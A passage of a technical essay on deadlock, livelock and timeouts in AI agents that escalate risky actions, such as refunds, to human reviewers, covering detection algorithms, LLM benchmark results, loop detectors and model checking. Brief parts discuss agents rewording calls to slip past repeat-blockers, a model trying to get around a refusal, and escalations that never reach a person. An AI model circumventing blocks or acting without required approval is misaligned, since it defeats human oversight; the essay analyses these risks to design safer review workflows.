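- **10:02** B starts a report about the same customer and waits for the record.
- **10:03** The reviewer opens another claim from this customer and waits for B's report.
- **10:04** The program reads the other two systems: the reviewer is waiting for B, and B is waiting for A.

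The three arrows form a cycle, but they never existed at the same time. A is about to finish and unlock the record. An operator who aborts A to break the supposed deadlock would interrupt a payment.

The collected states don't show the approval because the ticketing tool had already sent it when the program read the tool's state, but A's system had not yet received it when the program read that system's state. A consistent snapshot avoids this error. It includes every message still in transit and never shows a message as received but not sent. Here it would show the approval on its way to A, so A would not count as stuck.

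In 1985, Chandy and Lamport published a way to take such a snapshot. One party records its own state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections. Every other party does the same when its first marker arrives. A message that reaches a party after the party has recorded its state, but before the marker on the same connection, counts as still on its way. The method requires connections that deliver messages in order. The recorded states may come from different moments, but a deadlock in the snapshot is real and still exists afterwards, because deadlocks don't resolve themselves.

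Probes make a full snapshot unnecessary because each system checks its own current waits when a probe arrives. After 10:01, the ticketing tool would discard A's probe because the reviewer has already answered. But the proof relies on each party waiting until it gets what it asked for. If an agent withdraws its request, a probe already on its way can still cause a false alarm.

### When any reviewer will do

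A cycle of waiting does not prove a deadlock when any one of several answers is enough. Suppose A needs either of two reviewers, Kim or Lee, to approve a refund. Kim is waiting for B's report and B is waiting for A, which forms a cycle, but Lee is free and can approve the refund at any moment.

Chandy and colleagues define deadlock in this setting as a group of waiting parties with no messages in transit between them, where everyone who could release a member is also in the group. If Lee insists on B's report as well, then A, Kim, Lee and B form such a group. Extra reviewers therefore don't help if they all want the same missing document.

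Detection now takes two kinds of message, queries and replies. A sends a query to Kim and Lee. A waiting party forwards the first query it receives to everyone who could release it, and replies once they have all replied, if it has been waiting the whole time. It answers repeated queries from the same search immediately. A working party doesn't reply. If A gets replies from both Kim and Lee, it is deadlocked, because a reply means that the party can't help. As long as Lee is free, Lee doesn't reply and A raises no alarm.

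Approval rules often combine both kinds of waiting. A large refund may need consent from the fraud team *and* from either of two managers. Knapp's (1987) survey of distributed deadlock detection lists this "AND-OR" case as a separate model.

### How often language-model agents deadlock

The standard test for deadlock is a puzzle by Edsger Dijkstra. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

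Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this puzzle to five language models, with copies of the same model playing all five philosophers and moving at the same time. They ran 20 or 30 games per model. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of its games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, while philosophers who moved at random deadlocked in only 13%. Identical copies of a model presumably tend to reach for the same side at the same moment. The researchers then changed the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

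| Set-up | Games that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| original | 90% |
| one round of messages before each move | 87% |
| three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| instructions on which fork to take first | 0% |
| ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Every second philosopher was instructed to start with the other fork, which removes the circular wait. "Deadlock" is a slightly loose term here, because philosophers can put their forks down again and the count includes games that ran out of time.

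*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) covers newer models in 630 games in which the philosophers take turns. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, GPT-5.4 in 53%, and the small open model Qwen3-14B in 87%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but none of its philosophers ever ate. It still earned an average score of 0.83, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.87, because the scoring formula rewards a game without deadlock even if nobody eats.

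In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work and server repairs. They built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran each pair ten times under two-phase locking. In this classical database method, a program locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average, and working in parallel saved almost no time.

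In one run, an agent was repairing faulty services while another prepared a test release. Both began by reading widely, so each held locks on things the other wanted to change. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other to release a lock. The deadlock detector aborted the agent preparing the release, and that agent had to start again. The two tasks took 53 seconds in total, compared with 50 if they had run one after the other.

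The researchers chose tasks that conflict, so 0.81 is not a typical rate. But the cause applies more widely. Language-model agents read a lot and think for seconds or minutes between steps, so they hold locks much longer than ordinary database programs do. An agent that waits for a human while holding locks makes this worse.

Lyu and colleagues propose a system that puts the agents in a fixed order in advance and notifies only later agents when one makes a change, which rules out cycles. Payments and emails can't be undone, so they have to wait until all earlier agents have finished. If one of those agents is waiting for an approval that never comes, all later payments would presumably wait too.

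Other systems try to prevent deadlock by design. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a waiting agent wakes up to handle any request it receives, so no cycle of waits can form. An agent that has to stay halted until a reviewer answers can't do this unless its stopping rule lets it answer questions in the meantime. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for writing workflows that are free of deadlock by construction. Like AG EF closed, this guarantees only that every unfinished run can still be completed.

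### Agents that stay busy

A deadlock detector can't find a livelock, and Chandy and colleagues deliberately exclude this case. Deciding whether a running program will ever send the message that others are waiting for amounts to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

Many livelocks are retry loops. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that repeatedly call a model or tool without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one project, the software requests a plan from a model, ignores any error in reading the answer, and repeats the request until it gets an answer it can read. In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop ends only if the model produces a certain kind of output, such as a response that doesn't request a tool, and nothing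 guarantees that it will.

Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop of this kind, but the true share of agents that can loop is probably higher, because the search didn't cover loops that are invisible in the code, such as an agent that keeps trying a hopeless approach. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes such loops in sales negotiations as "compliance deadlocks". The other side demands something the agent isn't allowed to do, such as signing a confidentiality agreement. The agent politely declines, and the conversation continues without progress.

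Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave 24 simple tasks to a very small model (half a billion parameters). Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same run, and 29% of runs ended in a loop. The main cause seems to be that the failed call stays in the transcript, where the model tends to copy it. Deleting the failed call raised the share of exact repeats to 80%, because the model was then in the same situation as before and made the same choice.

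*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that carry out investigations. The most common was repeating earlier steps without progress, at 15.7%, while failing to recognise that the task was complete accounted for 12.4%. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports livelock rates between 0 and 100% for seven older models, but many of these rates are based on a single run.

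An escalation can also loop back to the agents without reaching a person. tianpan.co's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes an agent whose "escalate_to_human" tool opened a support ticket. Another team had set up a triage agent to read these tickets. It passed difficult ones to a specialist agent, which, when unsure, escalated to a human by opening a ticket. An audit found that no person had touched any of the sampled cases. The post names no company, so it is better read as an illustration than as evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Each agent hands the case on and treats its own part as finished, so the wait-for graph has no arrows and therefore no cycle to detect.

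### Why loop detectors misfire

Developers often try to catch such loops by looking for repetition. A typical rule, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is to compute a hash (a short code) from each tool call and its arguments, and report a loop if the same hash appears twice within the last *W* steps.

In a finite, deterministic system, a repeated state proves an endless loop, because the system will do again what it did last time. But an agent's full state includes its transcript, which grows with every step, so the full state never repeats. A detector has to compare something smaller, such as the latest tool call, and can therefore flag an agent that is still making progress or miss one that is stuck.

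If the refund agent files a claim with the reason "item arrived damaged", then refiles it with "customer reports a broken item", the two calls have different hashes, so the detector raises no alarm. But the agent has repeated the same failed attempt, because the receipt the reviewer wants is still missing. The detector can also raise false alarms, since an agent that checks every hour whether a parcel has arrived makes identical calls for a good reason. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of failed ones.

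Gumaan provides some evidence that the model was not getting around the block by rephrasing its calls. When the software blocked exact copies of failed calls, the share of repeats fell to 8%, and it was no higher when calls that differed only in spacing or argument order were also counted as repeats. However, a call with a reworded reason would still count as new, and larger models are better at rewording than the tiny model tested.

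Newer detectors try to compare meaning or progress:

- *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a phone, also looks for actions that leave the screen unchanged and for short cycles between a few screens.
- *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts repeated intentions as well as repeated actions, and has a similarity score or a language model decide whether two stretches of work match.
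- *CANDID* (2026) uses a simple rule to flag possible loops, then asks the agent's own model whether it is making progress. The model that got stuck therefore has to recognise that it is stuck.
- *Agent Mesh* (2026) stops an agent after four turns that neither bring in new information nor change anything. Reading a file again counts as progress only if the file has changed. An agent that keeps writing slightly different useless drafts might still pass.

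These methods probably catch more loops, but they all depend on a judgment that can be wrong, so none of them proves that an agent will stop.

### A number that can only fall

A proof is possible if the software counts attempts instead of judging them. Give each escalated case a whole number *N* and impose three rules:

1. Every retry, and every handover to another agent, lowers the number by at least one.
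2. When the number is zero, the only permitted move is to deliver the case to a named person.
3. An agent that has the case must eventually make a move, and may not close the case itself.

After *k* retries and handovers, the number is at most *N* − *k*. It can't fall below zero, so *k* is at most *N*. The agents must eventually move the case, and the only other move is delivery to a person, so every case reaches a person after at most *N* + 1 moves.

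In the circular escalation, suppose the case starts with the number 3. The handover to the triage agent lowers it to 2, the handover to the specialist agent to 1, and the return to the triage agent to 0. The triage agent must then deliver the case to a person. A reworded attempt lowers the number just as an identical one does. The drawback is that some agents will have to stop just before they would have succeeded.

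The proof also works if each agent gets a fresh set of retries. It then uses the number *h*(*R* + 1) + *r*, where *h* is the number of handovers left, *r* is the number of retries the current agent has left, and *R* is the number each new agent gets. A retry lowers this number by one. A handover also lowers it, because it subtracts *R* + 1 and adds back at most *R*. With three handovers and five retries per agent, there can be at most 23 retries and handovers in total before delivery.

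In practice, the proof fails most easily at the first rule. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a failure counter reset whenever the software rebuilt a sub-agent, so the agent could never reach its limit. In another, the loop never reached the check on its number of steps. Hou and colleagues warn that a limit on an inner loop doesn't bound the loop around it. In the circular escalation, the specialist agent opens a new ticket, so a number stored in the old one would be lost. The number has to stay with the case through every team's and vendor's system.

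The second rule matters too. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents, lets agents delegate work up to three levels deep by default, but its sub-agents can't ask a person anything and can only report to the agent above them. The limit ends the chain of delegation, but the main agent determines whether a person ever gets the case. The third rule needs a separate guarantee that each model call finishes. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* limits the number of rounds in one of its workflows, but explicitly doesn't guarantee that individual calls end.

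Even if all three rules hold, the proof covers only delivery. According to tianpan.co, an escalation tool returns the same confirmation whether a person reads the ticket the next day, a program processes it within seconds, or nobody ever opens it. The post therefore recommends measuring the share of escalations with a logged human action. A person who opens the ticket may still not decide. The case is then in the waiting state of the refund agent's model, where further waiting doesn't lower the number.

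## What does a timeout guarantee?

A timeout limits how long an agent waits for a reviewer. When the time runs out, the agent follows a default, such as refusing the request. A timeout lets a developer prove that every case ends, but not that a person decides it.

### Three demands that conflict

Suppose the shop makes three demands of its refund system:

1. The agent never takes a risky action without a person's approval.
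2. A person eventually decides every risky request.
3. The first two demands hold even if the reviewer stays silent forever.

No system can meet all three demands. If the agent files a risky request and the reviewer never answers, no person decides the request, so the system doesn't meet the second demand. A more capable agent doesn't help, and neither do reminders, because the reviewer can ignore those too.

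This proof doesn't use the first demand, but that demand becomes important if the shop weakens the second to "every justified refund eventually gets paid", no matter who decides. If the reviewer then never answers about a justified refund, the agent either pays without approval or never pays. The shop can now have any two of its demands, but not all three. It can find a reviewer who reliably answers, accept that some justified refunds go unpaid, or let the agent pay on its own.

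Another way to weaken the guarantee is to require only that every risky request eventually reaches a recorded outcome. The system can meet this requirement even if nobody responds, because the first demand forbids the agent from approving its own request but not from giving up on it.

*Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) makes a similar distinction for trades between blockchains, which are ledgers that many parties maintain together. Its example is a broker who buys theatre tickets for 100 coins and resells them for 101. The coins and tickets go into escrow, where a program holds them until the deal succeeds or fails. Under *strong liveness*, all transfers happen if everyone follows the protocol and accepts the deal. Under *weak liveness*, nobody who follows the protocol has assets stuck in escrow forever. Strong liveness is possible only while the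 network delivers messages within a fixed time. *Feasibility of Cross-Chain Payment with Success Guarantees* (2020) also weakens liveness in response to an impossibility result. Its guarantee that the recipient eventually gets the money holds only if the customers wait long enough before and after sending it.

### What a clock adds

Suppose the shop gives its reviewers ten minutes. Every escalated case then reaches a recorded outcome under four assumptions:

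- The software sets the deadline when the case enters the review queue, and nobody can postpone it.
- The clock keeps running until it passes the deadline.
- At the deadline, the software moves an undecided case to *expired* and can carry out the fallback without anyone's consent.
- The software eventually finishes its own steps, such as paying an approved refund and closing the case.

Either the reviewer decides before the deadline, or the clock reaches the deadline and the software moves the case to expired. In both cases only the software's own steps remain, so the case closes. AG(waiting → AF closed) therefore holds without any fairness assumption about the reviewer.

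The clock also fixes the numbering in the refund agent's first liveness proof, which failed because a waiting case kept the number 2. Suppose each step from waiting to waiting takes one minute, and give a waiting case with *r* minutes left the number 2 + *r*. A new request's number starts at 12 and falls by one every minute. Working gets 13, the decided states get 1 and closed gets 0, so every permitted step lowers the number.

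If reviewers can send a request back for correction, each resubmission starts a new wait. If resubmissions are unlimited, a case could circulate forever without missing a deadline. With at most *N* resubmissions and at most *T* minutes per wait, the total waiting time is at most (*N* + 1)*T*. For example, five resubmissions and a ten-minute limit per wait allow up to an hour of waiting.

The fourth assumption also implicitly depends on the bank, because the agent needs it to pay an approved refund. If the bank's system can hang, the payment needs its own time limit and fallback. The fallback shouldn't simply be to pay again, since the first payment may have gone through.

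*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that carry out contracts. A program called the Airlock isolates the agent and checks a proof before each action the agent takes. If the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the money in escrow without anyone's approval. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the money, again without waiting for a person to respond.

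### Answers that arrive at the last moment

The reviewer might click "approve" just as the case expires. One part of the system, such as a single database record, has to accept whichever comes first and reject the other. Otherwise the agent might pay a refund after telling the customer that the request has expired.

This is harder when two systems keep their own clocks. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) deals with purchases in which the customer's money is held in escrow while the seller's system reserves an item, such as a ticket. No rule can make the two holds expire at exactly the same moment. If the escrow expired first, the seller might issue the ticket without getting paid.

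The protocol therefore adds an earlier deadline for issuing the ticket, with a margin for delays and differences between the clocks. If the margin is ten minutes and the escrow expires at 12:00, the protocol allows no ticket after 11:50, even if the reservation is still valid. Purchases whose reservation is shorter than the margin can't use this form of escrow. Similarly, the refund agent's approval page could close after nine minutes if the request expires after ten.

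### Why a deadline is easier to monitor

A guarantee of "an answer within ten minutes" is a bounded response property and therefore a safety property, so an observer can recognise a violation as soon as ten minutes pass without an answer.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) examines what a monitor can establish by watching a single run. It gives "every request is eventually followed by a grant" as an example of a requirement that no monitor can check. The monitor can't report a violation while a request is pending, because the grant may still come, and it can't report success after a grant, because the next request may go unanswered.

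They also provide a rule that depends on counting negations. In a simplified form, it requires rewriting the requirement with only "eventually", "and" and "not":

**not eventually (request and not eventually grant)**

A monitor can detect every violation if each "eventually" without a time limit is inside an odd number of "not"s, and every success if each is inside an even number. Here the first "eventually" is inside one "not" and the second is inside two, so neither condition holds. If the grant must come within five time units, only the first "eventually" has no time limit. It is inside one "not", so a monitor can detect every violation but still can't confirm that the system will meet all future deadlines.

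*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a looser definition, under which a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to a final verdict. Every safety property meets this definition, because either some continuation contains a violation, which makes the verdict negative, or no violation is possible and the verdict is already positive.

A deadline is a safety property only if time keeps advancing. Suppose the deadline is minute 10, and a model allows events at minutes 9, 9.5, 9.75, and so on, without ever reaching minute 10. The reviewer never answers, but at every point an answer in time still seems possible. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Real time doesn't behave like this, but a monitor on a suspended computer has a similar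 problem because its clock never reaches the deadline.

Detecting a missed deadline is also different from preventing one. If the shop wants a person to answer within ten minutes, the software can only count how often the reviewers miss that target.

### Slow or absent?

Suppose Kim hasn't answered after ten minutes. Kim may be on holiday, or may be a minute away from approving the claim. The agent has the same information in both cases, so any rule based on that information has to treat them alike. The agent therefore risks either giving up on a reviewer who is about to answer or waiting for one who never will, and it faces the same choice when a longer limit expires.

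Computer scientists know this problem from machines that crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), studied a group of computer processes that each start with 0 or 1 and have to agree on one of the two. They assumed that every message arrives, but with no limit on its delay, and that the processes have no synchronised clocks and can't detect whether another process has died. They proved that no deterministic method can then guarantee a decision if even one process may die without warning. The proof constructs a run that never reaches a decision:

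1. At least one starting position is undecided, meaning that both 0 and 1 are still possible. Otherwise, there would be two starting positions that differ only in one process's value, of which one always leads to 0 and the other always to 1. If that process dies before doing anything, the others can't distinguish the two positions and must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
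2. From any undecided position, there is an order of events that delivers the oldest message to any chosen process and leaves the outcome undecided.
3. Repeating the second step for each process in turn produces an endless run in which every message arrives and every process keeps working, but the group never decides.

No process crashes in this run. But because one could, the method has to let the group decide even if any one process is missing, and this requirement allows unlucky timing to keep the group undecided.

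The theorem doesn't directly apply to a refund waiting for Kim, because Kim decides alone, so there is no agreement to reach, and because the refund agent has a clock, which the theorem excludes. The conflict between the shop's three demands follows from a much simpler argument. The theorem is more relevant to the software behind the queue if several servers must agree on whether a case was approved or expired. Fischer and colleagues conclude that every method for such agreement in their setting has a "window of vulnerability", during which one delayed process can make all the others wait indefinitely.

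They also stress that their result doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) gives solutions for systems whose delays are only partly predictable. In these systems, either the maximum delay is fixed but unknown, or it is known but holds only after some unknown moment. In practice, the known maximum then has to hold only until the group has decided.

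Their algorithms never produce conflicting decisions, however long the delays are, and they guarantee a decision once the delays are within the limit. The first guarantee follows from the definition of safety. Any disagreement between two processes would happen at a definite moment, and the network could still become reliable afterwards. An algorithm that is safe on every network that eventually becomes reliable must therefore be safe on all others too. An escalation system can follow the same pattern by never relaxing the approval rule and expecting decisions only while enough reviewers are at work.

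### Learning how long to wait

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), separate guessing which processes have crashed from the rest of the program. A *failure detector* keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and the list may be wrong. They judge the detector by *completeness*, which requires it to eventually suspect every crashed process, and by *accuracy*, which limits how often it suspects working ones.

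If a majority of the processes work, the group can reach agreement even with an inaccurate failure detector, as long as there is one working process that no working process suspects of having failed from some moment on. The detector may keep making mistakes about all the others. If it doesn't meet this standard, the group may never decide, but it still won't make conflicting decisions.

Chandra and Toueg describe a practical detector in which every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If the message is late, the others suspect the process has failed. If it then arrives, they stop suspecting the process and allow it more time in future. For example, suppose an agent initially gives Kim ten minutes to answer and doubles the limit after each late answer. If Kim always answers within 30 minutes, the agent wrongly suspects Kim at most twice, because the third limit is 40 minutes.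 But with that limit, it waits the full 40 minutes when Kim really is absent. If Kim's delays keep growing, the agent may never stop making these mistakes.

A footnote in the same paper mentions a more forceful approach, used by a system called Isis. When Isis wrongly suspects that a working process has crashed, it shuts the process down, which makes the suspicion true. Similarly, an approval link that stops working when the request expires prevents a slow reviewer from responding.

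The analogy between machines and people has limits. In the simplest models, a process follows its instructions until it stops for good. People come back from holiday, and they also approve requests without reading them. Approving without reading is closer to a Byzantine fault, in which a component may do anything. Dwork and colleagues show that tolerating *t* such faults takes at least 3*t* + 1 processes when delays are only partly predictable, compared with 2*t* + 1 for crashes. These formulas shouldn't be used to size a review team, because two competent people can honestly disagree about a refund.

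A process can send a message to show that it is alive, but people have no good equivalent. A green dot next to Kim's name shows that Kim's computer is on, but not that Kim is looking at the claim. The timeout may also change how people behave. If silence counts as refusal, a busy reviewer can refuse an awkward claim by ignoring it.

### What should happen when time runs out

The four common defaults give up different things:

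| Default | What the refund agent does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | closes the case without paying | justified refunds that the reviewer didn't get to |
| proceed | pays the refund | the rule that a person must approve it |
| pass on | asks another reviewer | time, and a guaranteed end unless the chain stops somewhere |
| undo | reverses the steps it has already taken | the work done so far, and any protection those steps provided |

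*Refusing* the action after a timeout is the natural choice when doing nothing is harmless. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' actions in which a timeout has the same effect as a human rejection. The system also deducts a fifth of the budget reserved for the action, so an agent can lose part of its budget because a reviewer was away.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, objects that refusing on timeout "answers for the person". A harness is the program that connects a language model to its tools and the user. In Joshi's harness, an approval request stays open until a person answers or stops the work, so the agent can stall. Recording "expired" instead of "refused" probably meets most of this objection, because the record shows that nobody decided.

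The agent also needs to be told who refused, or that nobody was there. Joshi warns that a model may try to get around a refusal if the message doesn't explain this. If a job is known to be unattended, such as one scheduled overnight, Joshi recommends refusing immediately, since waiting can't produce an answer.

*Proceeding* after a timeout means that an action no longer needs approval, and the reviewer only has a chance to object before the time runs out. This can be reasonable for harmless actions, but it rewards anyone who can keep the reviewer busy. A fraudster could file one large claim with hundreds of distracting ones and wait for the timeout.

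*Passing the request on* makes an answer more likely. If each of three reviewers misses one request in ten, independently of the others, all three miss only one in a thousand. But on a public holiday or during a network failure, all three are likely to be absent at once. As long as all three could stay silent, the shop's three demands still conflict, so the chain of reviewers has to end with another default.

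*Undoing* works only for steps that the agent can reverse without further approval. For example, the agent that withdrew $5,000 from one bank could return the money if it received no reply within ten minutes.

A default ensures an outcome but doesn't make anyone answer sooner. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) addresses this by requiring each party to pay a deposit. A party that answers within a reasonable time gets it all back. After that, the refund shrinks steadily to zero at the timeout. For example, if the deposit is $100, the reasonable time is two hours and the timeout is ten hours, a party that answers after four hours gets $75 back. Such a penalty would be risky for human reviewers because the quickest way to avoid it is to click without reading.

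### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Suppose a security agent detects at 3 a.m. that a computer on a company's network is behaving as if it has been hacked. The agent needs approval to disconnect the computer, but the reviewer is asleep. If the agent leaves the computer connected by default, an attacker can spread to other computers. If it disconnects the computer by default, it may cut off the machine that runs the company's payments over a false alarm.

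The proof that every case ends requires a fallback that needs no consent, but that fallback can still do harm. Suppose the company forbids disconnecting a computer without approval and also forbids leaving a hacked computer connected for more than ten minutes. If the reviewer doesn't answer within ten minutes, any default breaks one of the rules, because the computer has to be either connected or disconnected. The company therefore has to change one of the rules before an attack happens.

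Suppose a successful attack would cost $500,000 and a needless disconnection $20,000. Disconnecting the computer has the lower expected cost if the probability of an attack is above 20,000 / 520,000, or about 4%. But this rule relies on the agent's estimate of that probability, and an attacker who knows the rule could trigger false alarms to shut down important machines.

The company could approve temporary disconnection in advance for ordinary office computers and have the agent wake a second person before it touches anything critical. Automatic undo would be a bad choice, since it could reconnect a hacked computer after an hour just because nobody had looked at it. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), each human task has a deadline, and the organisation's policy defines the safe default. The policy could set a different default for each type of action, but somebody still has to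 decide which defaults are safe.

### Letting the agent work while a request waits

A timeout doesn't have to stop the agent's other work, because the software can store the halted action and let the agent continue. Some researchers call this approach escrow, and a series of papers by Marcelo Fernandez develops it for agents that need a person's signature.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) calls the signed record an Accountability Proof Block. The system supplies evidence about the halt, and a registered person adds a decision and reasons. The person's digital signature covers both parts, so the system can't forge the decision and the person can't alter the evidence unnoticed.

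One theorem in the paper is that every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed block. But the proof assumes that a signed block will follow once the evidence and a person with a valid key exist. Fernandez explicitly excludes signing devices that nobody can reach. The proof would also fail if a person had a working device but never signed, which the shop's third demand allows.

In the next paper, a program between the agent and its tools enforces the rule by blocking each halted call until the signature arrives. Fernandez acknowledges that this sacrifices liveness, and in May 2026 presented an alternative that puts the call into a stored priority queue while the agent continues. It comes with three theorems:

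- *Non-blocking soundness*: no risky call runs without a valid signed block, and no call runs more than once.
- *Timeout consistency*: a fallback decision is locally equivalent to an explicit one.
- *Escrow liveness*: if the person signs within the timeout window, the halted call resumes within a bounded time.

The liveness theorem assumes that the person signs in time. It guarantees that the software acts promptly on an approval, but not that an approval comes. If none comes, the fallback has to end the case, as in the refund agent's proof. The fallback's equivalence to an explicit decision presumably means that the software treats the call the same way in both cases, since nobody has examined the call when the fallback applies.

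In Fernandez's experiments, the escrow scheme achieved up to 81 times the throughput of the blocking version when 80% of calls triggered a halt. Throughput here is how much other work the agent gets through, not how quickly people approve requests.

An invented example shows how such a large number can arise. Suppose an agent makes ten one-second calls, and eight of them need a 100-second review. If the agent waits for each review, it needs 10 + 800 = 810 seconds. If it puts the eight calls into escrow, it gets through its list in 10 seconds, 81 times as fast. In general, if a share *h* of calls halts and a review takes *w* times as long as a call, the speedup is 1 + *hw*.

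A single reviewer still needs 800 seconds for the eight requests, so the last approval comes at almost the same time as before. Several reviewers could finish sooner, because escrow lets them work on the requests in parallel. But an agent that never pauses can fill the queue faster than people can empty it.

The gain also depends on the agent having other work that doesn't need the halted action. An agent that can't write the closing letter until a refund is approved will soon run out of things to do.

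*Mandato* (2026) sets aside calls that need confirmation so that long waits don't keep connections open. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can continue with other tasks or tell the user about the delay, and a message resumes the halted work when the reviewer decides.

The longer a request waits, the more likely it is that something relevant has changed. *Agent-First Tool API* saves the complete request and resumes from exactly the same point, which prevents the amount or recipient of a refund from changing after approval. But the customer may have received the refund through another channel in the meantime. *Faramesh* (2026) treats approval as new information and evaluates the action again before allowing it. *Right to History* also repeats its checks, including whether the agent still has the necessary permissions. A refund agent should both keep the approved details fixed and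 check again that the refund is still due.

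## What can a model checker prove about an escalation rule?

The liveness proofs for the refund agent so far assigned a number to each state by hand, which gets difficult once a system has hundreds of states. A model checker is a program that automates this work. It takes a requirement and a finite model of a system, then searches all the model's possible behaviours for one that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, it prints that behaviour as a counterexample. If it finds none, the requirement holds in the model, even for combinations of events that nobody thought to test.

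### How the search works

A model consists of states, the possible moves between them, and labels such as "waiting" or "closed" for what is true in each state. To check a safety property, the model checker follows every possible move from the starting state until it reaches a forbidden state or runs out of new states. A counterexample is a finite path to a forbidden state, such as from working to waiting to paid without approval.

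A liveness violation is an endless run, which no program can print in full. But in a finite model, an endless run must visit some state twice, and the system can repeat whatever it did between the two visits. So if the system can avoid *closed* forever, it can do so by following a path into a loop and repeating the loop. The checker can report the violation by printing just the path and the loop.

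For AF closed, a checker can search by elimination:

1. List every state except *closed*.
2. Cross out each state whose moves all lead to states that are not on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

Every state still on the list has a move to a state on the list, so the system can stay on the list forever. The case eventually closes from any crossed-out state, whatever happens. AG(waiting → AF closed) therefore holds if the system can't reach a waiting state that is still on the list.

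Some checkers use another method for requirements about single runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes this method. The checker builds a small machine that accepts only runs that break the requirement, combines this machine with the model, and searches the result for a loop.

### Four versions of the refund agent

The following four versions differ only in what can happen to a waiting request. The time limit is two minutes, to keep the models small.

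| Version | AG(waiting → AF closed) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. no timeout | fails | the case can stay in *waiting* forever |
| 2. no timeout, fair reviewer | holds | the fairness assumption excludes endless waiting |
| 3. timeout, then the agent asks again | fails | the case can expire and restart forever |
| 4. timeout, at most two repeat requests | holds | the repeats run out, provided the clock works |

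In version 1, the checker crosses out *approved* and *refused*, since both lead only to *closed*. *Waiting* stays on the list because it can lead to itself, and *working* stays because it can lead to *waiting*. The counterexample is a run that goes from *working* to *waiting* and then repeats *waiting* forever.

Version 2 has the same states and moves, but the engineer sets the checker to ignore runs in which the reviewer could always answer and never does. This excludes the only loop outside *closed*. The checker can then prove that cases close if reviewers answer, but it can't test whether they do.

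Writing the assumption down is still useful because others can then question it. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about computer systems, includes a theorem that no processor starves when several compete for locks. Its specification assumes weak fairness for every processor's steps and strong fairness for three kinds of step, two of which acquire a lock. *Anumati* (2026) models agents that must renew their consent to a policy when the policy or their own capabilities change. The guarantee that an outdated consent eventually leads to a new one also depends on weak fairness.

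In version 3, a request has two minutes left, then one, then it expires and the agent files it again. These three states form a loop that never reaches *closed*. A developer could easily miss this by checking only that every waiting request is eventually approved, refused or expired. Version 3 meets that requirement because each wait ends on time.

Version 4 allows two repeats, and the third expiry closes the case with a stated fallback. The model has 13 states because the checker must track how many repeats and minutes are left. In the first round, the checker crosses out *approved*, *refused* and the final *expired*. Each of the next ten rounds removes one more state, until the list is empty.

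A liveness proof needs a number that falls with every move, and the round in which the checker removes a state is such a number. *Working* gets 10, and the first waiting state gets 9. The earlier proofs constructed these numbers by hand, but the checker computes them automatically. The case may still close without a human decision, since no system can guarantee one if the reviewer can stay silent forever.

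The assumption that the clock keeps running is easy to overlook because it is built into the model. Every move from a waiting state either brings an answer or uses up a minute. If the engineer lets the server hang in the model, a request can stay at "one minute left" forever, and version 4 fails in the same way as version 1. Version 4 holds again if the engineer assumes that the server always resumes. This is a better assumption than assuming a fair reviewer, because the shop can monitor and restart its own server.

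### Small models and general proofs

One claim in version 4 has 13 states, but ten independent claims have 13¹⁰ combinations, or about 138 billion. Engineers therefore often check a small version of a system. The check in *Anumati* searches every behaviour within limits of three policy version changes, two capability changes and four recorded events per consent period. *Anumati* warns that this doesn't prove the result for larger numbers.

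A model can also be too small for a failure to occur in it. A model of a refund agent with only one claim can't show starvation, because starvation requires other claims that keep overtaking the first.

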